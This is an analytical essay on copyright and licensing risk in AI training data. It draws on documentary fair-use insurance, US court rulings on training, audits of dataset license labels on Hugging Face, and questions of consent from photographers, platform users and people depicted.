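Aufderheide and Jaszi (2004), a communication professor and a law professor at American University, interviewed 45 documentary makers for their study *Untold Stories*. Jonathan Caouette estimated that *Tarnation*, a home-made film about his family, had cost him $218 in cash. The final cost was $400,000, mostly for rights. PBS, the public broadcaster, would not show Robert Stone's *Satellite Sky* until he had cleared the rights to the science fiction films whose trailers he quoted. The trailers were in the public domain, but clearing the films cost his company $25,000.

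Broadcasters required an E&O policy, and insurers would not write one without a detailed record of clearances. The filmmaker Jon Else called the insurance a "chokepoint". Another filmmaker, Jeffrey Tuchman, complained that he couldn't offer to bear the risk himself, because the broadcaster's lawyers would reject the paperwork.

Documentary filmmakers feared lawsuits more than the number of lawsuits justified. Aufderheide (2007), in *How Documentary Filmmakers Overcame their Fear of Quoting*, reports that Jaszi could find only nine fair use cases about documentaries since 1996. Five plaintiffs had brought them, none a major studio or archive, and the filmmakers had won six. In the three they lost, the film had used the material for its original purpose. One of these films was a 16-hour biography of Elvis Presley that showed his performances mainly so that viewers could enjoy them, and advertised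 that it did. Nine cases is a small sample, and there was little to sue over while most filmmakers were paying for licenses. Still, a careful filmmaker could avoid using material for its original purpose.

Aufderheide and Jaszi then held meetings with experienced members of five filmmakers' organizations. They asked what unlicensed quotation the filmmakers considered fair, whatever insurers might think of it. Then they asked whether it would still seem fair if somebody did the same to their own films. Documentary makers own copyrights too, so the second question discouraged them from claiming too much. After a panel of copyright lawyers had reviewed the answers, the five groups published them in November 2005. The result was the Association of Independent Video and Filmmakers' *Documentary Filmmakers’ Statement of Best Practices in Fair Use*, which covers four situations and gives limits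 for each:

- A film that criticizes a work may quote as much of it as the criticism needs, but not so much that the film becomes a substitute for the work.
- A film may use popular culture to illustrate an argument if it credits the material, keeps each quotation as short as the point allows and draws on several sources where it can. Saving the cost of shooting equivalent footage is not a good enough reason.
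- A film may keep sounds and images that the crew captured by accident, provided that nobody asked for them and they aren't the main interest of the scene.
- A historical film may use material from the period if no suitable substitute exists and a license is unavailable or too expensive for a reasonable budget. The filmmaker can't have designed the film around that material.

A lawyer can apply these limits to a particular shot. The third situation probably covers a famous recording that is already playing when a documentary crew walks into a bar. It doesn't cover a record that the director asks the bartender to put on, or music that continues as a soundtrack after the film has cut to another scene.

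Byron Hurt's *Hip Hop: Beyond Beats and Rhymes* became the test case for insuring fair use. Hurt argues in the film that rap became more misogynistic as it became more commercial, and he quotes many songs and videos to make the point. According to the International Documentary Association's *Fair Use Put to Good Use*, the insurance broker Debra Kozee offered the film to insurers soon after meetings on the subject in fall 2006. Several were interested, and all of them wanted an opinion letter, in which a lawyer explains why an unlicensed use is lawful. Jaszi wrote it, and AIG insured the film. He had helped produce the standard he was applying, which presumably made the letter easier to write but less independent.

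Between January and May 2007, the four insurers most used by American documentary makers announced programs to cover fair use. AIG, ChubbPro and OneBeacon asked for an opinion letter. ChubbPro, which had been willing to consider such claims in principle, added a written fair use clause to its policies. Michael Donaldson, a lawyer who had advised on the Statement, reported that ChubbPro expected to accept letters from a panel of more than 50 attorneys.

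MediaPro required more. The filmmaker had to submit a complete shot list and get an opinion from one of a handful of approved lawyers, including Donaldson. Before the film's release, a lawyer also had to agree to defend it. A legal center at Stanford would defend some films free of charge if they followed the Statement, and private lawyers would take others at reduced rates (Gelman, 2007, *Fair Use Project Helps Launch Breakthrough Initiative For Documentary Filmmakers*). MediaPro would pay if the defense failed. The arrangement made it harder for a rights holder to win a settlement just by threatening an expensive lawsuit.

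MediaPro expected to charge $200 to $2,000 on top of the normal premium. If a failed defense cost the insurer $200,000, the $2,000 charge would break even at one such loss per hundred films, and the $200 charge at one per thousand. MediaPro had few cases from which to estimate the real rate, but several features made the risk manageable. The quotations were short, so a wrong judgment about one clip would not usually ruin the whole film. The Statement gave lawyers a professional standard for judging each clip. Lawsuits were rare, and courts had mostly sided with filmmakers.

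These accounts come largely from people who ran or supported the campaign, and insurers do not appear to have published how many fair use claims they later paid. The insurers' decision to sell the coverage is better evidence than the praise for it, because they were risking their own money.

Insurance Journal's *Media professionals want to know* (2007) reported on both MediaPro's program and Viacom's $1 billion lawsuit against YouTube. Viacom had demanded the removal of more than 100,000 clips, too many for a lawyer to cover in a shot-by-shot opinion. In size, at least, a training dataset is much more like YouTube than like Hurt's film.

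### What US courts have decided about training

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of language models in the same week of June 2025. Both sided with the developer on training, but for different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He accepted training as fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a new purpose, and noting that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. He also accepted the scanning, since each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had owned. But he held that building a permanent library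 of pirated copies, which Anthropic kept whether or not it trained on them, was a separate use and not fair. Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered whether Meta could train its Llama models on books from similar pirate libraries. He judged the downloading by its ultimate purpose, training, which he too found highly transformative. Market harm mattered most to him. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but in tests it produced no more than 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of license fees for training. Chhabria called this circular, because a rights holder can say the same about any unlicensed use. He was more interested in what he called market dilution, in which a model floods the market with competing works. The authors had offered no meaningful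 evidence of it, so Meta won. Chhabria said that such training would be illegal in many circumstances, and that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them.

Alsup had dismissed the same concern about competing works, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many rival books. Chhabria answered that an AI model, unlike a schoolchild, lets a single customer generate countless competing works in very little time.

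On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first appeals court ruling on AI training. Its decisions bind federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages rated by how well they answered it. They based many questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. The ruling concerned 2,243 headnotes that the contractors had plainly copied. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair.

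Ross had argued that its customers never saw a headnote. The judges replied that both companies used headnotes to help people find law, and called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how they distinguished Ross from earlier defendants who had needed to copy software to make programs work together. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million uncopyrighted opinions but used headnotes because it was quicker, and the court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

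In April 2026 the same court found that UpCodes, a website that republishes technical standards word for word, was probably making fair use of them. The standards had become part of building codes, so the site was showing people what the law is. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the deciding factor in the UpCodes case was the owner's failure to prove that the site was taking its market. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, could show that some law firms had switched to Ross.

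Lawyers disagree about how far the Ross ruling reaches. Ross's system generated no text, and the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that the court's reasoning still threatens defendants in generative AI cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

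The next important ruling will probably come from New York, where *The New York Times*, other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Both companies have asked the judge to rule, without a trial, that training is fair use. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the news organizations oppose the request. The Justice Department supports the companies. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had not ruled by early November 2026 and that publishers are asserting claims over 10.8 million works. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion. The actual minimum could be lower, because some works may not qualify and a court may count a compilation as one work.

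### Could a lawyer write the opinion letter?

A lawyer who writes a fair use opinion letter for a documentary can watch the film and see nearly everything a judge would later see. For a training run, the lawyer would have to ask the developer how it obtained each source, what copies it made and kept, whether the model can reproduce them, and what the finished product competes with. The letter's conclusions could vary greatly depending on the answers.

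Suppose three developers ask for one. The first bought a million print books and scanned them to train a general chatbot. The second trained a similar chatbot on the same books but downloaded them from a pirate library. The third trained a research tool on a competitor's summaries, as Ross did. The table shows how the four fair use factors apply to each, based on the rulings so far.

| Factor | Bought books | Pirated books | Tool that competes with its source |
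| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the use | Favors the developer, since both San Francisco judges found training highly transformative | Training may still qualify. Alsup counted a permanent pirated library against the developer, while Chhabria judged the download by its purpose | Against the developer, because product and source serve the same purpose |
| Nature of the work | Against the developer for novels and other expressive books | Same | Slightly favors the developer if the material is published and largely factual |
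| Amount taken | Favors the developer, although it copies whole books, because training needs them and users don't receive them | Favors the developer for training, but Alsup found any copying too much for the pirated library | Against the developer if it could have used free material instead |
| Effect on the market | Favors the developer unless the owners prove dilution | Alsup thought each pirated copy replaced a sale. Chhabria found no proof of harm | Against the developer, because customers can switch |

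The first developer could probably get a letter, though a qualified one. The lawyer would want receipts for the books and tests showing that users cannot extract long passages. Print books are the easier case because e-book licenses may forbid training, and fair use doesn't necessarily excuse a breach of contract. The lawyer would also have to warn the insurer about dilution. If chatbot-written novels later take sales from human novelists, a plaintiff could produce the evidence that was missing in *Kadrey* and that doesn't yet exist for the lawyer to inspect.

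The second developer's lawyer could defend the training, but defending the download would be risky. Chhabria's reasoning helps, although his ruling covered only the authors who sued in that case. Alsup doubted that any later use could justify taking pirated copies of books that were on sale. The U.S. Copyright Office took a middle position in its report on training, concluding that knowing use of pirated works should count against a developer but not settle the matter. The lawyer could honestly advise that one judge would probably rule for the developer and another would not, but that advice would be of little use to an insurer. A developer who knowingly used a pirate library might also lose coverage because policies usually exclude willful violations.

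The letter for the third developer would have to be negative, at least if the developer can be sued in the Third Circuit. Many American technology companies can be, because they are incorporated in Delaware. Ross also pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Brinsa reports that this did not help, because the court regarded each headnote as a complete work and asked whether Ross had needed to copy it. The lawyer could usefully advise the developer to rewrite the training questions from the free court opinions, just as a film lawyer advises replacing a poster when the set decorator can easily do so.

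Even careful lawyers may get the answer wrong. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who first heard the Ross case, refused in 2023 to decide fair use without a jury. In 2025 he revised his ruling and found against Ross. He called the questions on appeal "hard under existing precedent" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal*, 2026). An insurer that had accepted a favorable letter in 2023 would have lost, even though it had reasonable grounds for accepting it.

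It would also have lost on every headnote at once. A film with a hundred clips raises about a hundred separate fair use questions, and its lawyer can get two of them wrong without great expense. Training on a million books raises much the same question for every book, so if the lawyer is wrong, damages at the statutory minimum could reach $750 million if the books were registered in time. An insurer could spread documentary risk over many small films, but a single ruling on training could cause losses at several developers at once.

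### Does training need a license at all?

All this assumes that the missing license is a problem, which many developers and some copyright scholars dispute. They argue that copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts, techniques or patterns in the work. A novelist can learn from a thriller how to delay a revelation without owing its author anything for the technique. On this view, a model does much the same when it adjusts its weights to predict the next word. The copy made along the way is a technical step, and no one reads that copy for enjoyment. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the New York court that training is "among the most clearly transformative uses" a court has considered.

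Precedent gives this argument some support. Google scanned entire libraries without a license for each book, and the courts ruled that this was fair use. Brinsa explains that Google had built a search tool, which served a different purpose from reading. If training is fair use for the same reason, a developer does not need a chain of title for each book, just as Google did not need one for its search index.

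Supporters of this view also argue that copyright stops others from selling substitutes made from an author's expression, but does not protect the author from new competitors. If it did, romance novelists could sue anyone who learned the genre from their books. Supporters add that lost training fees cannot count as market harm, because counting them assumes that the developer owed a fee in the first place. Both San Francisco judges accepted the point about fees, but Bibas did not. In 2025 he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross, and Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026) says that the appeal judges also found harm to potential markets.

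I think, as a matter of predicting courts, that would be too strong a conclusion to draw from Google Books.

Google's index helped readers find books and could lead them to buy copies, whereas a chatbot can write something for them to read instead. Chhabria thought the typical romance or spy novel could lose much of its market this way, even if chatbots never copied a sentence from one. That is a question of evidence, and authors in later cases know what to collect.

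The argument also has little bearing on how a developer gets its copies. A student who learns from a stolen textbook may use the knowledge freely but is still liable for the theft. Alsup's ruling roughly follows this logic, and it cost Anthropic far more than the training did. A developer that needs no license to train may therefore still need proof of where it got each book.

Whether the finished product's use of the works is fair is a separate question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked the New York court in October for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo, the foundation thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. A lawyer who agreed could sign a letter for the training run but refuse to sign one for the chatbot.

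## What audits of dataset licenses have found

A film producer has to tell the insurer about any gaps in the chain of title, but nobody has to do this for a public dataset. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have looked for gaps from outside by comparing the license shown on a dataset's page with whatever evidence of the real terms they could find. All of them found serious gaps, but they counted different things, so a figure such as "96.5% of datasets" is easy to misread.

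### Missing and wrong labels

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, carried out the first large audit. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to answer questions or follow instructions. Many of the datasets add new material to text that someone else wrote. For SQuAD, a well-known reading-comprehension dataset, researchers took excerpts from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them.

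For each dataset, an annotator collected every license mentioned in the research paper, on GitHub (the main public site for software code), on Hugging Face and on Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their code and data. The annotator then looked for a license that the creators had given to the data itself, not the code published with it. If there were several, the strictest one counted. Each dataset then fell into one of four groups: commercial use allowed, non-commercial only, academic only, or unspecified. The researchers then checked which group each dataset would have fallen into based on each of the three sites.

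The license was omitted, meaning that the site showed none, for 72% of the datasets on GitHub, 70% on Papers with Code and 69% on Hugging Face. The annotators failed to find a license for only 31%, so most of the omissions were for datasets that did have a license somewhere.

An entry counted as an error if the site's license group differed from the annotators' group. The error rate was 65% for Hugging Face, 57% for GitHub and 46% for Papers with Code. A blank also counted as an error if the annotators found a license, so the headline figures for omissions (above 70%) and errors (above 50%) overlap and can't be added together. Of the 1,203 errors on Hugging Face, 894 were blanks. The other 309 were labels in the wrong group, which made up 54% of the 569 datasets for which the site showed a license. Much of the variation between quoted percentages comes from the choice of site and the treatment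 of blanks. Some comes from rounding, since the preprint's introduction gives 66% for Hugging Face and its table gives 65%.

Of the 309 wrong labels on Hugging Face, 288 were too permissive. More than half of those 288 labels allowed commercial use of datasets for which the annotators could find no data license. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the license on a project's code for a license on its data. Hugging Face also showed 122 of the 432 datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use as open to commercial use, which is more worrying for a commercial developer.

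Two of the researchers' choices affect these numbers. They treated datasets with no stated license as less restricted than those with a restrictive one, arguing that creators who attach no license have imposed no conditions. By law, however, an owner who grants no license keeps all rights by default, and later auditors have counted unlicensed datasets that way. The researchers also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial license. Those terms forbid customers from using a model's output to develop competing models, and about 12% of the datasets contained such output. These datasets could make up around half of the restricted group. But the terms are a contract and may not bind a developer who never agreed to them.

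The annotators also accepted the dataset creators' ownership claims. For SQuAD, they recorded what its creators permitted without checking every right in the underlying text. A dataset could therefore pass the audit with a correct label even if its chain of title was broken.

Later counts cover far more datasets in less depth. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, found that only 27.6% of 175,000 datasets on Hugging Face had a license declared in a form that software could read. Most datasets on the site are obscure, so this figure is weak confirmation of the earlier omission rate. Among the 185 most popular datasets, which account for about 85% of all downloads, the researchers found some license information for 156 (84%). Developers who use only popular datasets will therefore find license information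 missing far less often than the site-wide figure suggests.

The information was not always usable, though. Sixteen of the popular datasets were labeled "other", and nine of those were bundles whose parts had different license terms. One dataset, LIMA, has a non-commercial license unless its sources have stricter terms, in which case those apply. Users have to find out for themselves which terms apply. The page for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels, has no license terms but does have a long essay on the ethics of using the books without their authors' knowledge.

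The share of models with no declared license shows little sign of falling. Stalnaker and colleagues found it to be 62%, and RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026) reports almost 70%, although the two counts may have used different methods.

### Labels without license text

These audits treated a correct license label as sufficient. In February 2026, Jewitt and colleagues tested for permissive washing, in which a label indicates free use but the supporting license text and notices are missing.

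The researchers started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those that at least one user had liked, along with the older models from which these descended. They linked models to datasets using the models' pages, which can name the datasets used for training. To find applications, they searched GitHub for each model's full name. A name might appear only in a comment or a reading list, so they analyzed the structure of each Python file and kept the ones whose code loads the model. They also dropped applications that no GitHub user had starred. This left 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. Popular items appear in many chains, so the collection contains only 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

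In 28,724 of the chains, all three items had one of the main permissive licenses (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). The first test used a license scanner to search the files of every item in these chains for the license text, accepting a match of 90% or more, and for a copyright notice naming an owner.

| Item | Number tested | Had license text | Had copyright notice | Had both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
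| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Of the permissively labeled datasets, 96.5% had no license text, and only 23 met both conditions. Large organizations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organizations on Hugging Face, seven passed.

The second test was whether notices were kept when datasets and models were reused. For the few datasets and models that had passed the first test, the researchers looked for the same notice, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, in the models and applications built from them. Models preserved the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 links (27.59%), and applications preserved the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%).

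The first percentage is very imprecise because it is based on only 58 links. Even if those links were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%, and they aren't independent, because they come from at most 23 datasets. The percentage for loss between models and applications is based on a much larger sample.

Applications did far better than datasets on the first test, but the method favored them. The researchers took a dataset's license from the label on its page and an application's license from its files, so an application without license files would rarely have entered the sample. On a fairer comparison, 39.8% of applications, 93.4% of models and 96.5% of datasets lacked a dedicated license file. Ordinary software has licensing gaps too, but far fewer. Earlier studies that Jewitt and colleagues cite found incomplete licensing in 7% to 15% of packages in three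 large software libraries, and no license file in 34% of GitHub repositories. Programmers on GitHub are used to putting a license file beside their code, while uploaders on Hugging Face mostly put the license in the description page.

A researcher who uploads her own dataset and labels it MIT has told people fairly clearly that they may use it, even if she omits the license text. A court would probably be reluctant to let her sue someone who relied on the label. Jewitt and colleagues are more cautious and consider the permission ambiguous without the text. The risk is greater for a company that distributes a model without its original notices, because courts in the United States and France have enforced the conditions of open-source licenses. Whether a trained model must also carry the notices of its training data is unsettled, and the researchers don't try to decide it.

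### Restrictions that disappear along the chain

In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) traced the origins of datasets much as a producer's lawyer traces a novel back through every sale of the film rights. They built a program at LG AI Research, a Korean corporate laboratory, that starts at a dataset's page and follows links to find everything used to make the dataset, including AI models and software. It repeats the search for each item it finds until there are no more. The program scores the dataset and all these items on 18 criteria, such as whether the terms allow commercial use or modification. The dataset's final score on each criterion is the lowest that it or any of the items received.

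The researchers ran it on 3,612 datasets. The 3,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face in September 2024 made up most of the sample, and the rest came from the Data Provenance Initiative's collection, so the two audits are not fully independent. Including ancestors, the audit covered 17,429 items, and the longest chain went back 16 steps. Judged by their own terms alone, 2,852 datasets were suitable for commercial use, but only 605 of those (21%) remained suitable when their ancestors' terms were also counted.

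Some of the other 79% have an ancestor whose terms rule out commercial use. Others may be open to commercial use but have an ancestor whose terms the program could not find, and an item with unclear permission cannot get a commercial rating. The program located terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items. The 2,852 datasets appear to include only those with at least one known ancestor, since a dataset without ancestors has nothing to inherit. The 21% is therefore the share that a cautious lawyer would approve for commercial use among datasets made from other items.

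The program found datasets' direct ancestors more accurately than individual lawyers did, scoring 81% to their 64% on 216 test datasets. The score is the number of correct finds divided by the total of correct finds, false finds and missed ancestors. Finding three of a dataset's four ancestors plus a false one, for example, scores three out of five, or 60%. The program took 53 seconds and cost $0.29 per dataset, while a lawyer took 40 minutes and cost $207. At those rates, checking all 17,429 items would cost about $5,000 with the program and $3.6 million with lawyers.

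Kim and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes spread. If the system wrongly identifies a dataset as an ancestor, it also adds that dataset's own ancestors, and because the lowest score determines the result, one bad match can disqualify a dataset. A missed ancestor can make a dataset look safe when it isn't. According to LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, which describes the public version of the system, attorneys also check the findings, but the company does not guarantee their accuracy.

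In the newest audit, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains forward from datasets to applications, using much the same method as in February, and recorded each item's license type. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared license. A few famous datasets account for most of these cases. Developers had trained 243 of the models on one of them, ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labeled pictures, and had given 208 of those models a definite license. However, the researchers put blank and "other" labels in the same class, so some of these datasets may have terms that didn't match any of the listed license options.

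In the remaining 87,639 chains, every item had a recognizable license. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every type of license with stronger conditions survived less than 7% of the time. Share-alike licenses, which require people who adapt a work to release the result on the same terms, survived in 739 of 15,678 cases. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences, is labeled Apache-2.0 and used by 1,656 applications. Its page lists 21 training datasets, of which three have share-alike terms and nine have no declared license.

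The contrast between 95.1% and 7% exaggerates how much people have overridden license terms. Most open software has a permissive license, so an application built from a permissively licensed dataset will usually have a matching license even if nobody checked the upstream terms. An application's license also normally covers only its own code, so a program that loads someone else's model when it runs is not necessarily offering that model on new terms.

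The evidence is better where developers build one model directly from another, because the new model usually keeps much of the old one. Stalnaker and colleagues found 274,104 such pairs on Hugging Face, and the licensing differed within 24% of them. In 11,001 pairs, or 4% of the total, the original model had a common non-commercial license and the new one had Apache-2.0, which allows commercial use. In another 7,427 pairs, the license changed from Apache-2.0 to a non-commercial one, which is generally allowed.

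Some of the relabeling probably happens because uploaders don't know the license terms. The license for Meta's Llama 3 models requires the name of any derived model to begin with "Llama 3", but only 473 of 3,335 models under that license complied. The uploaders of the rest had kept the license label, so they can't have been trying to hide where the models came from.

*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found that 55.46% of 908,449 linked models had a compliance risk or a conflict in their license entries. The vast majority of these problems were faults in a model's own description page.

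### How a non-commercial dataset ends up under Apache-2.0

The license for wukong100m, a dataset of web images with Chinese captions, forbids commercial use and derivatives. Jewitt and colleagues found 89 models trained on the dataset, all released without this restriction.

A student trains an image-search model on wukong100m and uploads it to Hugging Face. In the upload form, she lists wukong100m as the training data and chooses Apache-2.0, the most common license on the site, because she is happy for anyone to use her work. The site does not compare the license with the training data she listed.

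A startup then looks for an image-search model that it may use commercially. It finds hers and builds it into a shopping app whose own code has an MIT license. The startup runs a standard license checker, which reports Apache-2.0 and MIT, two compatible licenses. Such checkers track software components and do not check a model's training data. Nobody at the startup has a reason to visit the dataset's page, two clicks away, where the words "non-commercial" still appear.

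Kim and colleagues' method would catch the problem. On the criterion for modification, Apache-2.0 gets the top score of 5 and a ban on derivatives gets 1, so the model inherits a 1. But the method works here only because the student named her dataset. If she had left that field empty, as most uploaders do, the app would have appeared to have no license problem.

It is much harder to say whether anyone has infringed copyright. The student licensed a model that she had made herself, and courts have not settled whether such a model is a derivative of its training data. The dataset has a Creative Commons license, which doesn't restrict uses that the law already permits. If fair use or a text-mining exception covers her copying, the ban on commercial use may not apply. The dataset's compilers also took the images from the web and probably own few of them, so the photographers might have a claim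 even if the student had obeyed the dataset's license.

### Laundering, washing and infringement

The student's label is license laundering because it is looser than the terms of her source. If she also left out the text of the Apache license, that omission is permissive washing. Infringement depends on what somebody did with a protected work, and it can happen with or without either labeling fault.

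| Case | License laundering | Permissive washing | Infringement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A researcher labels her own dataset MIT and omits the license text | No | Yes | Unlikely if others use it as the label allows |
| A compiler relabels non-commercial photos as Apache-2.0, with the full text and a notice | Yes | No | Depends on the use and on exceptions |
| A company sells a product trained on a dataset correctly labeled non-commercial | No | No | Possible |
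| Someone packages pirated books under an MIT label without the license text | Yes | Yes | Very likely in the copying of the books, whatever a court decides about training |

Books3 was close to the last case. It contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated with an MIT license label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Jewitt and colleagues' definition of "laundering" is broader than the table's. It includes any change from one type of license to another, even to a stricter one, and any definite label on something made from an unlicensed source.

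The third case is one reason why the error rate in labels doesn't measure infringement. The product might infringe even if every label is right, and auditors who check only labels would miss it. A wrong label also does no harm if nobody relies on it or if the use needed no permission. The auditors count a mislabeled dataset once, however many people use it, and they don't know what those users did with it.

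A wrong license label leads to a lawsuit only if the work's owner notices the use, cares about it and can pay for a case. The American rulings on training so far concerned pirated books and a competitor's headnotes, and none of them depended on whether a dataset's license label was accurate. The share of datasets with a bad label is a little like the share of films with a missing release. An insurer would need to know both that share and how often the people affected sue, and none of these audits measures the second.

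### What auditors cannot see

All of these audits depend on what people choose to publish. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face name their training data, and they cannot tell whether the people who uploaded them are more or less careful than the rest. Stalnaker and colleagues found a higher share, 30%, among 187 of the most popular models. The audits mostly exclude the leading commercial models, because their developers release neither the models nor a full list of sources.

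Closed datasets could be in better or worse order than public ones. A company can buy a commercial license for a dataset publicly labeled non-commercial, or remove doubtful sources before training, and outsiders would see neither step. They might not see piracy either. Anthropic, for example, acquired pirated books, and Judge Alsup could describe in detail how it did so because the company had to hand over internal records in the lawsuit. An insurer could ask for the same kind of records before covering a developer, but an auditor working from public web pages cannot get them.

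## Consent that a license does not record

A dataset can pass all of those audits and still contain people who never agreed to be in it. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs meant to make face recognition fairer. Photographers had posted the pictures on Flickr under Creative Commons licenses. NBC News found photographers who did not know IBM was using their work, and nobody had asked the people in the pictures. Checking the licenses would not have helped those people. The current Creative Commons licenses expressly exclude publicity, privacy and similar rights.

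Consent can be missing in at least four ways, and the law treats each one differently.

| Case | Who can consent | Can they withdraw? | What the law looks at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An owner licensed a work before anyone foresaw AI training | The copyright owner | Rarely, unless the contract or a statute allows it | The wording of the license |
| A platform passes on its users' posts | The user, for material the user owns | Depends on the terms | The platform's contract, plus data protection |
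| A person performs or is depicted | That person, or sometimes the heirs | Yes for consent under data-protection law, usually no for a paid release | Publicity, privacy and biometric law |
| A website refuses crawlers | The site operator can post the signal, but only the rights holder can reserve copyright | At any time, for future visits | In the EU, whether the text-mining exception still applies |

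### Old licenses and platform terms

When home video arrived, American courts had to decide whether old licenses covered it. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney for *Fantasia*, allowing Disney to record the music in any manner or medium for the film. An appeals court in New York held in 1998 that the license covered videocassettes. Ten years earlier, an appeals court in California had reached the opposite result for a song in the film *Medium Cool*. The song's license covered cinemas and television, and the owner had kept all other rights.

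By the same reasoning, a photographer who licensed a picture "for any purpose" in 2010 has probably allowed training. But a court might read even a broad license more narrowly in this case, because training is a different kind of use, while a videocassette is another way to watch the same film.

An owner usually can't cancel a license because a new use has appeared. Creative Commons licenses are irrevocable, so the photographer can stop offering one, but people who already have the picture keep their permission. US law lets authors end many grants after 35 years, but that is little help against a model trained this year. German law is more generous when a contract covers kinds of use that were unknown when the author signed it. The author can revoke the part covering those uses until three months after the other party sends notice of the new use. The notice only has to go to the author's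 last known address.

Platform terms normally leave the copyright with the user and give the platform a license that it can pass on. In 2024 the discussion site Reddit sold Google access to its users' posts for a reported $60 million a year. Under contract law, the users had agreed to this by accepting the terms, though probably few had read them and nobody could negotiate them.

A license of this kind protects only companies that get it from the platform. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, the news agency AFP took Daniel Morel's photographs from Twitter and argued that Twitter's terms allowed this. A federal judge disagreed, and a jury later awarded Morel $1.2 million from AFP and Getty Images. A developer who scrapes a platform without a contract is in much the same position as AFP and has to rely on fair use or a text-mining exception.

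Facebook's license ends when the user deletes the post, whereas Reddit's is perpetual and irrevocable. Under either license, deleting a post does not remove it from a model already trained on it. Regulators can sometimes force a developer to delete the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built with customers' pictures, after accusing it of misleading those customers. For an insurer, such an order is a different kind of loss from damages, because the developer loses the product.

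In the EU, a platform may be able to train AI on the personal data in its users' posts without their consent. In 2025, a Cologne court refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta had relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground for using personal data that doesn't require consent, and had given users a way to object.

### Performers and people in pictures

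Suppose a woman posed for a stock photographer in 2010, was paid, and signed a model release. Stock releases typically let customers alter the picture and use it in any medium, including those not yet invented, for anything except pornography and defamation. As a matter of contract, her release probably covers training by a developer who licensed the picture from a stock agency.

The release may still fall short under other laws. Illinois requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face, and to explain why it is collecting the scan and how long it will keep it. A 2010 release that doesn't mention face scans is unlikely to be enough. Measuring faces for a recognition system plainly involves such a scan, but it is disputed whether training a general image model does. In the EU, if the developer relies on the woman's consent to use her personal data, she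 can withdraw that consent at any time, though this doesn't make earlier use unlawful. If the developer relies on a different legal ground, she may only be able to object. Getty Images introduced a new model release in 2022 that deals with biometric data and machine learning, which suggests that it did not want to depend on the old wording.

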